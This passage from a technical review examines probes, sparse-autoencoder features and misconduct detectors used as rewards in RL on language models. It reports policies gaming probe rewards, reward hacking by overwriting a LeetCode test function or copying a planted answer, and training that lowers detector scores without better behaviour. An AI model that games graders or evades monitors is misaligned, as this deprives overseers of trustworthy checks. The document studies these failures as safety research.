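Suppose one of four rollouts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the probe scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Subtracting the mean probe score of the other three rollouts from each reward gives advantages of 0.80, −0.43, −0.47 and −0.40. A rollout's own probe score doesn't affect its advantage, so the policy gains nothing by raising it, and a bad probe only adds noise.

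Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this version but did not run it, so whether it speeds up learning is unknown. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a frozen reward model used this way did no harm but brought no clear benefit.

### Gradient access as an explanation

Yeung and Ramaswamy explain all these results by saying that the less gradient access the policy has to the probe, the better the outcome. But the policy had no gradient access in the usual sense in any of their experiments, because the probe's score was a detached number from a frozen snapshot.

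The designs differ in how much a wrong answer can gain from a high probe score. When the probe is the sole reward, a wrong answer can earn as much as a correct one. In the product design it can earn at most 0.1, and when the probe is a selector or baseline it adds nothing to the reward. This explains the collapse without referring to gradients. However, the results don't show steady improvement as the probe's influence on the reward decreases, because the product did slightly better than the selector.

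Yeung and Ramaswamy also contrast the probe's failure as a reward with its success when they used it only to select among finished rollouts. Choosing the best of 16 by probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But this selection applies much less optimisation than reinforcement learning does. Wahi cites a bound on the KL divergence from choosing the best of n samples, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. A flawed response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear among the 16 samples for only about one problem in 600. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection at each step, starting from a policy that earlier steps have already moved towards high scores. With β = 0.001, the KL penalty did little to prevent this.

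Their most surprising claim is that training against the probe gave its direction a causal effect on the model's answers. To test this, they steered the model by adding a vector along the probe's direction to the activation at the end of the reasoning. They then let the model continue and compared its accuracy with that after adding a random vector of the same length. At three steering strengths, the differences in accuracy between the probe's direction and the random one were −7, +2 and −3 points on the checker-trained model, and +4, +8 and −5 points on the final policy from the first run.

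The claim rests on the 8-point difference in accuracy at the middle steering strength. Accuracy there was 25.3% with the probe's direction, 17.0% with the random vector and 23.7% without steering. Most of the difference therefore came from the random vector lowering accuracy, while the probe's direction raised it by only 1.6 points, or one or two problems. With about 100 partial solutions per condition, the standard error of the difference between the two directions is about 6 points if the samples are independent. The same policy had an accuracy of 27.8% without steering in another of their steering tests, which also suggests that these measurements are noisy.

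The other test steered along a second direction that also predicts correctness but was not used as the reward. This changed accuracy by at most 2 points relative to steering along a random vector, which the authors interpret as evidence that training affected only the rewarded direction. With this much noise, the difference between the two directions could easily be due to chance. Settling the question would require more problems, several random directions and a repeat of the training run.

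The fall in accuracy is much too large to be sampling noise, and it occurred from both starting points. But the two runs used the same probe, task and algorithm, and neither was repeated. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yeung and Ramaswamy reproduced the probe's accuracy (an AUROC of 0.97) and the gain from choosing among 16 rollouts (8.6 points). They did not train this larger model with the probe as its reward, so the collapse may or may not occur at that size. They also did not test the ordinary sum r + λs with a small λ.

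Prasad and colleagues' policy, by contrast, kept improving when trained on probe scores. Their reward included extra checks on form and relevance, their probes read the original model throughout, and their policy was about 24 times larger, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. One possible reason is how easily a policy could raise its score by actually improving. The Countdown policy in the second run could have learned better arithmetic, since the same model did so in 100 steps when trained on the checker's reward. But a change in the text or activations raised the probe's score to 0.86 within 20 steps, long before better arithmetic could have raised it that far.

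## Sparse-autoencoder features as rewards and as credit signals

Yeung and Ramaswamy could only guess after training what their Countdown probe had rewarded, because the probe's direction in activation space had no description. SAE features usually have descriptions, so developers may be able to tell before training what they will reward. This helps only if the description is accurate and remains accurate as the policy changes. Researchers have used SAE features to score responses in a reward model, to choose between candidate actions, and to divide credit among the tokens of a response. Only the third use has a well-controlled result in online reinforcement learning.

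### Choosing features and turning them into a score

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, and few of them matter for any one goal. To find these, developers can collect good and bad responses, average each feature's activation over both sets, and take the difference:

dᵢ = (mean of fᵢ on good responses) − (mean of fᵢ on bad responses).

They then pick a set P of features with large positive differences and a set N with large negative ones. The score of a response is

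s = (sum of fᵢ over P) − (sum of fᵢ over N),

with each feature averaged over the response's tokens. *SAFER* (2025) applies this kind of contrast to a reward model. It runs the chosen and rejected responses from a safety dataset through the model and looks for features associated with safety.

Ranking features by the raw difference in mean activation between good and bad responses favours features with large activations. Suppose feature A averages 0.8 on good responses and 0.3 on bad ones, while feature B averages 6.0 and 5.2. B has the larger difference, 0.8 against 0.5. But if A typically varies by 0.5 between responses of the same kind and B by 8, A separates the two sets far better. Dividing each difference by this variation ranks A above B.

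A large dictionary also makes chance findings likely. If none of 65,536 features were related to quality, about 3,300 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. Developers therefore need to check their chosen features on responses they didn't use to select them.

The alternative is to learn a weight for every feature. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, compute

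r = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

and fit the weights to pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is small when the preferred response scores much higher.

Both scores resemble a linear probe. As long as the same features stay active, each fᵢ is a linear function of the activation h, and so is their weighted sum. The score is then a linear probe whose direction changes whenever a feature switches on or off, so it can pick up style and other confounds just as a probe can.

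### Features that mark a finished answer

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* that a contrast between good and bad responses can easily mislead. From a public collection of GRPO rollouts with rewards between −1 and 3, they labeled 1,000 with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad. They ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations, and tested whether the features separated the two sets.

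They measured separation by the silhouette score, which is near 1 when examples lie much closer to their own class than to the other and near 0 when the classes overlap. The score was 0.005 for all the features and rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and mapped these into a few dimensions. Much of this increase comes from selecting features that separated these examples and then measuring the separation on the same examples.

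The good and bad responses also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Of the good responses, 99% contained a boxed final answer and 100% closed their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. A classifier given only words and phrases reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out responses. Another, given only the length and whether the response closed its reasoning section and boxed its answer, reached 0.70.

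Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete, but their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. The figure of 0.70 has a spread of ±0.20. Removing the answer-formatting words lowered the text classifier's cross-validated AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.83, so other vocabulary also distinguishes the two sets, and it is unclear how much of that vocabulary reflects completeness. All the results come from single runs. Still, developers who rewarded these features could not assume that they were rewarding better reasoning.

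A feature with activation 1 whenever a response contains a boxed answer, and 0 otherwise, would have a mean difference of 0.99 − 0.69 = 0.30. The largest differences that Nagilla and colleagues found were around 0.1, so this feature would rank near the top, and a policy could get the reward by boxing any answer, correct or not. Comparing only finished responses to the same question would remove this particular confound.

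Reinforcement learning seems to strengthen features related to notation and layout. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, while several that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in the problem. The researchers then added the strengthened features' directions to the original model's activations. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Developers who choose reward features by comparing a model before and after a short training run may therefore end up rewarding formatting.

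### Silent features, wrong labels and outdated dictionaries

A linear probe gives almost every response a slightly different score, but an SAE feature is zero most of the time. If a feature is zero on every rollout in a group, it has no effect on the advantages. Suppose a feature for admitting uncertainty is active in one rollout out of 1,000. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight would include such a rollout, so the policy rarely gets a chance to learn from it. When one rollout in a group does activate the feature and everything else in the reward is tied, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, however weak the activation was. Differentiating through the SAE does not help when a feature is off, because the slope of ReLU is zero there.

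A feature's label can also overstate how well the feature matches a concept. In Zhang and colleagues' model, GPT-4o wrote the labels from passages that activated each feature. It labelled one feature "ethical considerations" and reported no clear deviations from that theme, but one of the passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature has a positive weight, and the model computes its reward from the last token of the response, so a policy trained on this reward might learn to end every answer with a polite stock phrase. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight, and its examples include a harmless joke about tourists in a bar.

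If training changes the model, an SAE fitted to the original may reconstruct the new activations badly. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SAEPO* by running identical texts through Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the average cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932. They call this a modest decrease, but the share of the activation that the reconstruction misses, roughly 1 minus the squared cosine, rose from about 8% to 13%. Of the 1,000 most frequently active features, 94.3% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. This overlap is reassuring for common features, but a reward built on ten rare ones could still go wrong.

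*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses an SAE trained on pooled activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints. The small rise in reconstruction error reported earlier is therefore even weaker evidence about an SAE fitted only to the original model. Pooling works well for studying a finished run, but developers who need a reward during the run don't yet have the later checkpoints. They could use checkpoints from an earlier, similar run instead.

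For some SAEs, the number of active features, a common check on quality, also can't reveal a bad fit. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each token, so the count is k even when none of them matches the activation well. Zhao and colleagues used a variant that fixes the average count over a batch, so its average is equally uninformative. Better checks are the reconstruction error on the current policy's text and how often each rewarded feature is active.

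A study of SAE rewards needs a control with random or untrained features, because even a feature set that passes ordinary tests may owe little to what the SAE learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose decoder stayed frozen at its starting values. In one comparison, the frozen version explained 27% of the variance in the activations, against 81% for the trained one. But a classifier that used a single feature to predict a concept had an accuracy of 0.709 with the frozen version and 0.766 with the trained one.

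### A reward model with an SAE inside

Zhang and colleagues built the Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM) from Llama 3 models. They first trained a TopK SAE on middle-layer activations at the last token of each of 50 million text sequences. They then removed all later layers, attached a linear head to the SAE features, and trained the resulting model on about 80,000 preference pairs.

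SARM computes its score from SAE features of its own activations. In reinforcement learning, it would replace an ordinary reward model, so these features would determine the whole preference reward. The policy would be a separate model and could affect the score only through its text. Preference training froze the SAE encoder but updated the layers below it, so the encoder's inputs could drift away from the activations the SAE had learned to reconstruct.

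On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models identify better responses, the 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. In a more controlled comparison, replacing SARM's trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered its score to 68.4. Training the SAE on tokens throughout the text instead of final tokens gave 71.5.

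These results suggest that the learned features help, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the main comparison, which is the same shortened Llama model with a linear head directly on its activations and no SAE. Smaller versions of SARM scored only 62.5 and 64.2. In the version built from 3-billion-parameter Llama, the score depended heavily on the choice of layer, ranging from 36.2 at layer 7 to 64.2 at layer 21. Varying the number of active features from 48 to 240 changed the score by less than one point.

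The SAE makes the reward easier to edit than a single probe direction does. Zhang and colleagues found a feature associated with safety, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the benchmark. Scores for the preferred responses to safety questions rose, while scores for the other responses hardly changed. However, they tested fixed responses and did not train a policy on SARM's scores, so it remains unknown whether an edited weight would make a policy safer or only lead it to write whatever activates the feature.

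### Choosing robot actions by SAE reward

Selecting for features can fail even without any training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a robotics study from ICML 2026, tested this using an SAE on the activations of Octo-Base, a model that controls simulated robot arms. Some SAE features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot some were associated with success.

The researchers then generated several candidate sequences of actions and executed the one with the highest SAE reward. This reward was the only basis for the choice, and the model's weights stayed fixed. The selected candidates had much higher SAE rewards than random ones, but the robot did not complete more tasks:

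| Method | Successes in 4 episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo-Base as normally used | 4 |
| Researchers' own sampling procedure, without reranking | 3 |
| Candidate with the highest SAE reward | 1 |
| Random candidate | 1 |
| Candidate chosen by random features | 1 |

With four episodes per method, even the difference between 4 successes and 1 could be chance, so the study can't establish that SAE reranking does harm. Random candidates gave the same result, which suggests that any harm came from the reranking set-up and not from the features. Reranking greatly increased the score, with no sign of a benefit. Altered representations can't explain this, because no weights changed. Features associated with success across complete episodes may be poor guides to the next action.

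### Adding features to the GRPO reward

The most direct test would add an SAE score to the task reward and train a policy on the sum. One self-published report claims that doing this with Qwen3.5-4B raised accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 64% to 83%. The author used 50 answers to problems of this kind to choose ten features associated with correct answers and ten associated with wrong ones. During GRPO, the author applied the SAE to the current policy at every token and added the resulting score to the reward for correct answers, with λ = 0.1.

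This evidence is weak because the result comes from one random seed and 100 test questions, and the forum where the author submitted the report rejected it. In an earlier stage with matched runs, the policy trained with SAE features reached 76% and the one trained on correctness alone reached 74%, a difference of two questions. The final run trained for longer and tripled the learning rate partway through, and the author ran no matching version without the SAE reward. Longer training at the higher rate could therefore explain the whole improvement from 76% to 83%.

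The report also notes that the number of active features stayed at about 128 on unfamiliar text. Its TopK SAE was set to keep 128 features, so this number does not show how well the SAE fits that text. A search found no stronger experiment that adds SAE features to the total reward in online reinforcement learning.

### Dividing credit among tokens

Zhao and colleagues' method, SAEPO, leaves the reward alone and changes only the advantages, which then differ from token to token. It uses a frozen SAE, fitted to the original model, to compare the current policy's activations across rollouts. It works as follows:

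1. The policy writes eight rollouts for a question, and a checker marks each one right or wrong.
2. The SAE turns the activation at each token into a list of feature strengths.
3. The software compares each token's features with those in every other rollout, giving the closest matches the most weight. This yields an average similarity to the correct rollouts, s⁺, and to the wrong ones, s⁻.
4. The token's score is S = ρ(s⁺ − s⁻), where ρ is twice the number of rollouts in the smaller class, divided by eight.
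5. The software standardises the scores over the batch and adds them to the ordinary advantage with a weight of α = 2.

Suppose six rollouts are correct and two are wrong. Ignoring the small bonus for correct format, the wrong rollouts have an advantage of −1.73. A token in one of them has a similarity of 0.80 to the correct rollouts and 0.70 to the other wrong one. With ρ = 0.5, its score is 0.05. If the batch has a mean score of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the standardised score is 1. The token's final advantage is then −1.73 + 2 × 1 = 0.27, so training makes the token more likely even though the answer was wrong.

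This design avoids several problems of a fixed SAE reward. No feature is permanently good or bad, because the method uses the checker's verdicts on each question to determine which features count in a token's favour. The signal doesn't disappear when one feature is rarely active, because the comparison uses all the features. When all rollouts are right or all are wrong, the SAE has no influence, whereas an SAE score added to a GRPO reward would determine the whole update.

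SAEPO can still change the objective even though it leaves the reward unchanged. The SAE term has a standard deviation of 2 across tokens, so at many tokens it outweighs the checker's advantage. It also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which relies on later rewards canceling earlier ones, because SAEPO credits each token only with its own score. Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected SAE term equals a policy gradient for success, with some questions weighted more than others, plus an error. The error is small only if similarity in SAE features predicts which continuations will succeed, and they don't claim that this always holds.

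They tested the link by editing single steps in the original model's solutions. Introducing an error in 304 correct steps lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and fixing 120 wrong steps raised it by 0.16. The introduced errors also reduced the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 74% to 17%. Since each edit changed only one step, completeness can't explain these differences, although it could still influence the score elsewhere when wrong rollouts are cut short.

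The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with and without SAEPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAEPO | GSPO | GSPO with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.56 | 38.68 | 36.63 | 39.55 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.43 | 49.97 | 47.73 | 50.15 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Base | 35.29 | 41.92 | 41.71 | 43.07 |

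SAEPO improved the average in all six comparisons, each with the same number of rollouts. The largest gain, 6.63 points on OLMo, partly reflects a weak baseline, since GSPO alone reached almost the same accuracy. The averages also give small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. On the 1.7B model with GRPO, seven extra correct answers on the 83 AMC competition problems account for almost half of the 3.12-point gain. If all 2,878 problems counted equally, the gain would be about 2 points.

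For this model, Zhao and colleagues repeated the GRPO experiment with three random seeds. SAEPO averaged 39.32, compared with 36.03 for plain GRPO and 36.77 for the strongest rival method of assigning credit to tokens, and it scored highest with every seed. SAEPO's average on coding benchmarks was also higher for all three models, but the gains were less consistent. With GRPO on the 4B model, SAEPO solved 52 of 228 LeetCode problems instead of 25 but did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

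It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the SAE. Using raw activations instead of SAE features gave 36.53 on the 1.7B model, about one point above plain GRPO. Zhao and colleagues also trained three encoders on the policy's own mathematics rollouts. The SAE scored 40.12, an autoencoder without the sparsity requirement scored 38.50, and a network trained to predict whether a rollout was correct scored 35.40. Sparse features did better in both comparisons, but each comparison used one seed, and neither included a random dictionary. Accuracy was 38.68 at layer 21, which they used, and between 35.92 and 37.33 at the other four layers. They compared layers on the same benchmarks used for the main results, so the reported gain may be somewhat optimistic.

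Finer credit can also take more compute than it is worth. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tested a method that scores each step by sampling continuations from it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method led GRPO at equal numbers of updates but finished 14.3 points behind at equal numbers of generated tokens. SAEPO needs no extra samples. Reading and comparing the features added about 1.1 seconds to an 81-second training step, but the policy also wrote longer responses, bringing the step to 92 seconds. After 5.66 hours of training, accuracy on the training problems was 28.7% with SAEPO and 22.2% without. This comparison excludes the 8.1 GPU-hours needed to train the SAE, more than one reinforcement learning run took, so the time advantage depends on reusing the SAE.

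## Penalising detected misconduct and keeping a detector for checking

Developers can also use an internal score to discourage conduct that the task reward would otherwise pay for, such as cheating on a unit test. If d is a detector's score for the misconduct, the total reward is

R = r − λd.

Developers who use a detector's score to penalise misconduct during training may need the same detector afterwards to check whether the model still misbehaves, but training on the score could make the detector less reliable for this check.

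### False alarms and misses

Suppose the detector gives d = 1 to rollouts it flags and 0 to all others. It flags a share t of cheating rollouts (its recall) and a share f of honest ones (its false-alarm rate). Successful cheating earns the same task reward as a correct solution, r_c, while an honest failure earns r_w. After the penalty, cheating earns r_c − λt on average and honest failure earns r_w − λf. Cheating is therefore worse than failing honestly only if

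λ(t − f) > r_c − r_w.

When a score only supplements the task reward, its weight λ has to stay below the reward gap between right and wrong answers so that the task comes first. A penalty for cheating has to exceed that gap, because cheating earns the full task reward. With task rewards of 1 and 0, a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, λ must exceed 1.25 for cheating to earn less on average than an honest failure. A correct solution that triggers a false alarm then ranks below an honest failure that isn't flagged.

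A group of four rollouts might contain a correct solution, a correct solution that the detector wrongly flags, an honest failure and a detected cheat. With λ = 1.5, their rewards are 1, −0.5, 0 and −0.5, and their GRPO advantages are 1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82. Training discourages the wrongly flagged solution as strongly as the cheat. If the detector misses the cheat, the advantages become 0.96, −1.35, −0.58 and 0.96, and training encourages the cheat as strongly as the unflagged correct solution.

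Undetected cheating does the most harm on hard problems, where the cheating rollout may be the only one in its group to earn the task reward and so get a very large advantage.

### The LeetCode benchmark

*Steering RL Training* tested such penalties on Qwen3-4B, using GRPO and 992 LeetCode programming problems. The grader called a test function that the policy's own code could overwrite. The prompt named the function but did not mention this loophole. The policy earned 3 points for passing either the real tests or its own, and 0.5 for correct formatting.

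Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of responses. When trained without a penalty, it found the loophole in every run, usually after 80 to 100 steps, and the resulting models cheated on 79% of test problems.

The researchers then fitted a logistic-regression probe to the original model's activations at layer 34. The cheating examples came from models that had already learned to cheat. The probe had an AUROC of 0.99, and its threshold gave a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. Flagged rollouts lost 3 points of reward. The post does not specify which model's activations the probe used during RL training.

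In three runs with this penalty, no policy learned to cheat. The researchers compared the probe with a simulated detector that used the true labels with 10% flipped at random. In one of three runs with that detector, the policy learned to cheat, and the cheating rate averaged 15% across the three. The probe seemed to work better than the simulated detector, although it was less accurate, at only 80% during training. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating.

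The accuracy figures don't support this comparison. Each run produced 51,200 rollouts, of which at most three cheated in the runs with the probe penalty. Nearly all the probe's errors must therefore have been false alarms, at a rate of about 20% instead of the intended 5%. Three cheating rollouts are far too few to estimate the probe's recall.

There are also too few runs. Most either avoided cheating almost completely or cheated at a rate of 40% to 60%. A penalty that fails in one run out of three on average would still produce three clean runs in a row about 30% of the time.

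The penalty in the failed run was too small. A cheating rollout received 0.5 points when the detector caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 for a failed but well-formatted answer. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.10. Their comparison leaves out false alarms on honest failures, but 4 would still have been enough, since the inequality above includes them and requires a penalty of more than 3.75.

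With false alarms included, an honest attempt at a problem that the policy solves with probability p earns an average reward of 0.2 + 3p. At a penalty of 3, cheating therefore earned a higher average reward on any problem that the policy solved less than 20% of the time. The policy's average success rate on the training problems was about 20% at the start.

Screening is an alternative to the penalty that leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. Across all detectors, the rate of cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But at equal detector accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening. A false alarm under screening only removes a good solution from the batch, while a penalty trains the policy against that solution. For example, penalties from a language model judge still gave some protection, because the judge caught 85% to 95% of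 cheating rollouts. But it was right only about half the time, and the policies learned less about coding.

### Ten runs instead of three

The same group later obtained much less encouraging results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which used ten runs per condition and doubled training to 400 steps. Their main probe was attention-based, with a small nonlinear layer, and read the activations of the current policy. They fitted it to general examples of deception and similar behaviour, not to cheating on these problems. When they used this probe as a penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs, and coding performance ended slightly below that of the untrained model.

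Simulated detectors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did as well as or better than real detectors with similar or higher accuracy. This reverses the ranking from the three-run benchmark, although the probe and the length of training also differed. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the pattern of errors. If a detector misses a random 10% of cheating, the policy has no pattern to exploit. A detector that always catches nine of ten equally common kinds of cheating and always misses the other has the same recall, but the policy can learn to use the kind it misses. The inequality must therefore hold for each kind of cheating the policy can produce, not just on average. Some studies have found that models trained against a detector came to score well on it without behaving any better.

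Wong and colleagues got better results with a more specific probe, which they fitted to cheating responses from three earlier runs and tested on an easier set of problems. It suppressed cheating in reruns with the same three random seeds and in seven runs with new seeds. But in the runs with new seeds, the probe's score on identical text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 lower under the trained policies than under the original model. In the reruns, the score was unchanged. With the general probe, the score fell by 0.24.

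Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty, with no gradient through the probe, is enough to cause a representation shift that lowers the score. But learning to cheat may itself cause some of the shift by changing how a model represents cheating. In a follow-up analysis, another researcher found that the score on fixed cheating transcripts fell by 0.17 after training with no probe penalty.

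Light or infrequent penalties did not stop cheating. Stronger penalties suppressed it better but were associated with a larger representation shift. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated into mostly wrong answers. Screening with a probe produced no representation shift, although some policies still learned to cheat. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening over penalties when the detector is a probe.

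Training on easier problems also made models less likely to learn to cheat. Without any detector, models learned to cheat in 60% of runs on the easiest problem set and in all runs on the hardest. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because cheating adds less reward when honest attempts often succeed.

Wong and colleagues then used a lower threshold, easier problems and screening together in two other tasks. In medical chat, where the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combination reduced such agreement by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training. In short biographies, where the reward favoured detail over accuracy, it reduced responses full of false claims by only 9 points. The biography probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its own dataset but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

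### When reading the output is enough

A probe is worth using only if it detects something that a simpler check misses. In a small self-published experiment from 2026, the author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on arithmetic problems, using a grader deliberately made to accept a particular wrong number as well as the correct answer. The prompt gave this number as the answer from a previous attempt. Within about five steps, the policy stopped calculating and copied it.

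The author then fitted a linear probe to the trained policy's activations, averaged over the response. It separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every case, and even the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, where a probe could have given an early warning, the AUROC was only 0.565.

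The author next changed the grader to require several lines of working, hoping to produce cheating that was harder to see. The policy learned to solve the problems instead, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. These were single runs on one small model, and the probe was never part of the reward.

The LeetCode benchmark has the same limitation. A short program can check whether a solution redefines the test function and whether it passes the real tests, which is how the researchers obtained their true labels. The benchmark is useful for studying how penalties affect a policy, but it can't show that probes detect misconduct that isn't visible in the output.

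### Training against toxicity probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested whether toxicity remains detectable after training against probes. Both of their methods train on a fixed collection of texts, so neither is online reinforcement learning. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training and asked it to respond to toxic online comments.

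Each probe was a logistic regression on the average activation at layer 20, fitted to 500 responses. A separate text classifier supplied the labels and measured the final toxicity.

One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The original model generated five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response with the lowest probe score was the preferred one and the response with the highest score was the rejected one. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

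The other method was supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, which would normally make the model more toxic. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's probability to the loss and differentiated through the frozen probe. The probe was applied to the activations of the model being trained, whereas in DPO it was applied only to those of the original model.

The table shows the share of toxic responses to 100 test prompts and two measures of detectability. Unused probes were fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes were fitted to the trained model.

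| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, unused probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. DPO reduced toxicity with either kind of scorer, while fine-tuning with a probe only slightly limited the increase in toxicity. Toxicity remained detectable after training against probes. The probes used in training had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.987 after DPO, and 0.942 and 0.958 after fine-tuning.

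Wehner and Fritz found it surprising that toxicity was easier to detect after DPO with probes than after DPO with the text classifier. They suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that the probes detect. This explanation is doubtful, because DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of fixed texts. The probe is used only to build the preference pairs, so preserving its accuracy does not lower the loss. The toxic responses left after training with the classifier may simply have been harder cases.

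The difference could also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once, and only 11 to 15 of the 100 test responses were toxic. If they computed the AUROCs on the same responses, the standard error of a value near 0.87 would be about 0.07.

Using ten probes did not reduce toxicity more than using one. With DPO, using ten was associated with a higher AUROC for probes not used in training, but with fine-tuning it was not. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when developers can fit new probes after training. That conclusion is reasonable for toxicity, which a text classifier can label at any time, but it is less helpful for hidden misconduct, because fitting a new probe requires labels that developers may not be able to get.

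### The dispute over training on internals

*Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes the best-known argument for a ban, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He would allow training on a model's final output but never on the process that produced it or on the tools for inspecting that process. People use those tools to detect misbehaviour. If training teaches the model to pass inspection, people can no longer detect misbehaviour when they most need to.

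In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda calls this an isolated demand for rigour. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and developers already accept this for outputs. He sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently, and thinks the answer depends on facts researchers haven't yet established. He also questions how much a ban would protect. Interpretability can serve as a test set only if it works, and he doesn't yet trust any lie detector.

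A commenter replied that developers who train on behaviour can still inspect the model's written reasoning and its activations. If they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further to inspect, and the model may have changed only how it represents the behaviour.

Nanda answered that there are many ways to use a model's internals. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. Developers would have to test this possibility for the tools they plan to rely on.

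They also disagreed about the burden of proof. The commenter expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it damages detection, and thinks the companies should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda thinks other researchers could easily test for such damage, but that critics would also have to show either that the technique fails at its purpose or that the tools it breaks are important.

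*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers could train on interpretability tools if they did no capability training during or after that stage and ran their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before it. This would rule out the reward R = r − λd, which trains on the task and the detector at the same time. Evaluating the earlier version also can't reveal anything the model learned later.

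A more workable condition is that some detectors stay out of training and do not fail together with those in the reward. Researchers can then study penalties and still check the result. However, it is difficult to establish that two detectors fail independently.

### What makes a detector held out

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of misconduct, and developers train against detector A and keep B for checking. B catches 90% of what A misses if their errors are independent, but none of it if they miss the same rollouts. Each detector's recall is the same in both cases, and its AUROC can be too, so developers should measure B's recall on the misconduct that A misses. They need to repeat this measurement after training, because the policy may have moved towards kinds of misconduct that both detectors miss.

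The unused probes in Wehner and Fritz's study were only partly held out. They came from different samples than the training probes but used the same layer, source of comments and labelling classifier. An error by the classifier could therefore affect both the probes and the final measure of toxicity, as with Gemini in Goodfire's experiment.

Two probes can have very different weights and still produce similar scores, so the low average cosine similarity between the weight vectors of Wehner and Fritz's probes, 0.25, which they cite as a sign of diversity, doesn't show that the probes' scores differ. For example, suppose activations vary independently along three perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along each of the others. Two probes with weights (0.5, 0.866, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.866) have a cosine similarity of 0.25. Each score has a variance of 25.75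 and their covariance is 25, so the scores have a correlation of 0.97. Wehner and Fritz scaled every entry of the activations to the same variance, but if the entries are correlated, a few directions can still account for most of the variance. The correlation between the probes' errors is a much better test of diversity than the angle between their weights.

Using a different layer doesn't guarantee independence either. Layers add to the same residual stream, so information about writing style at layer 20 can still be present at layer 27. Using different training data helps more, provided the two datasets don't share a confound such as length.

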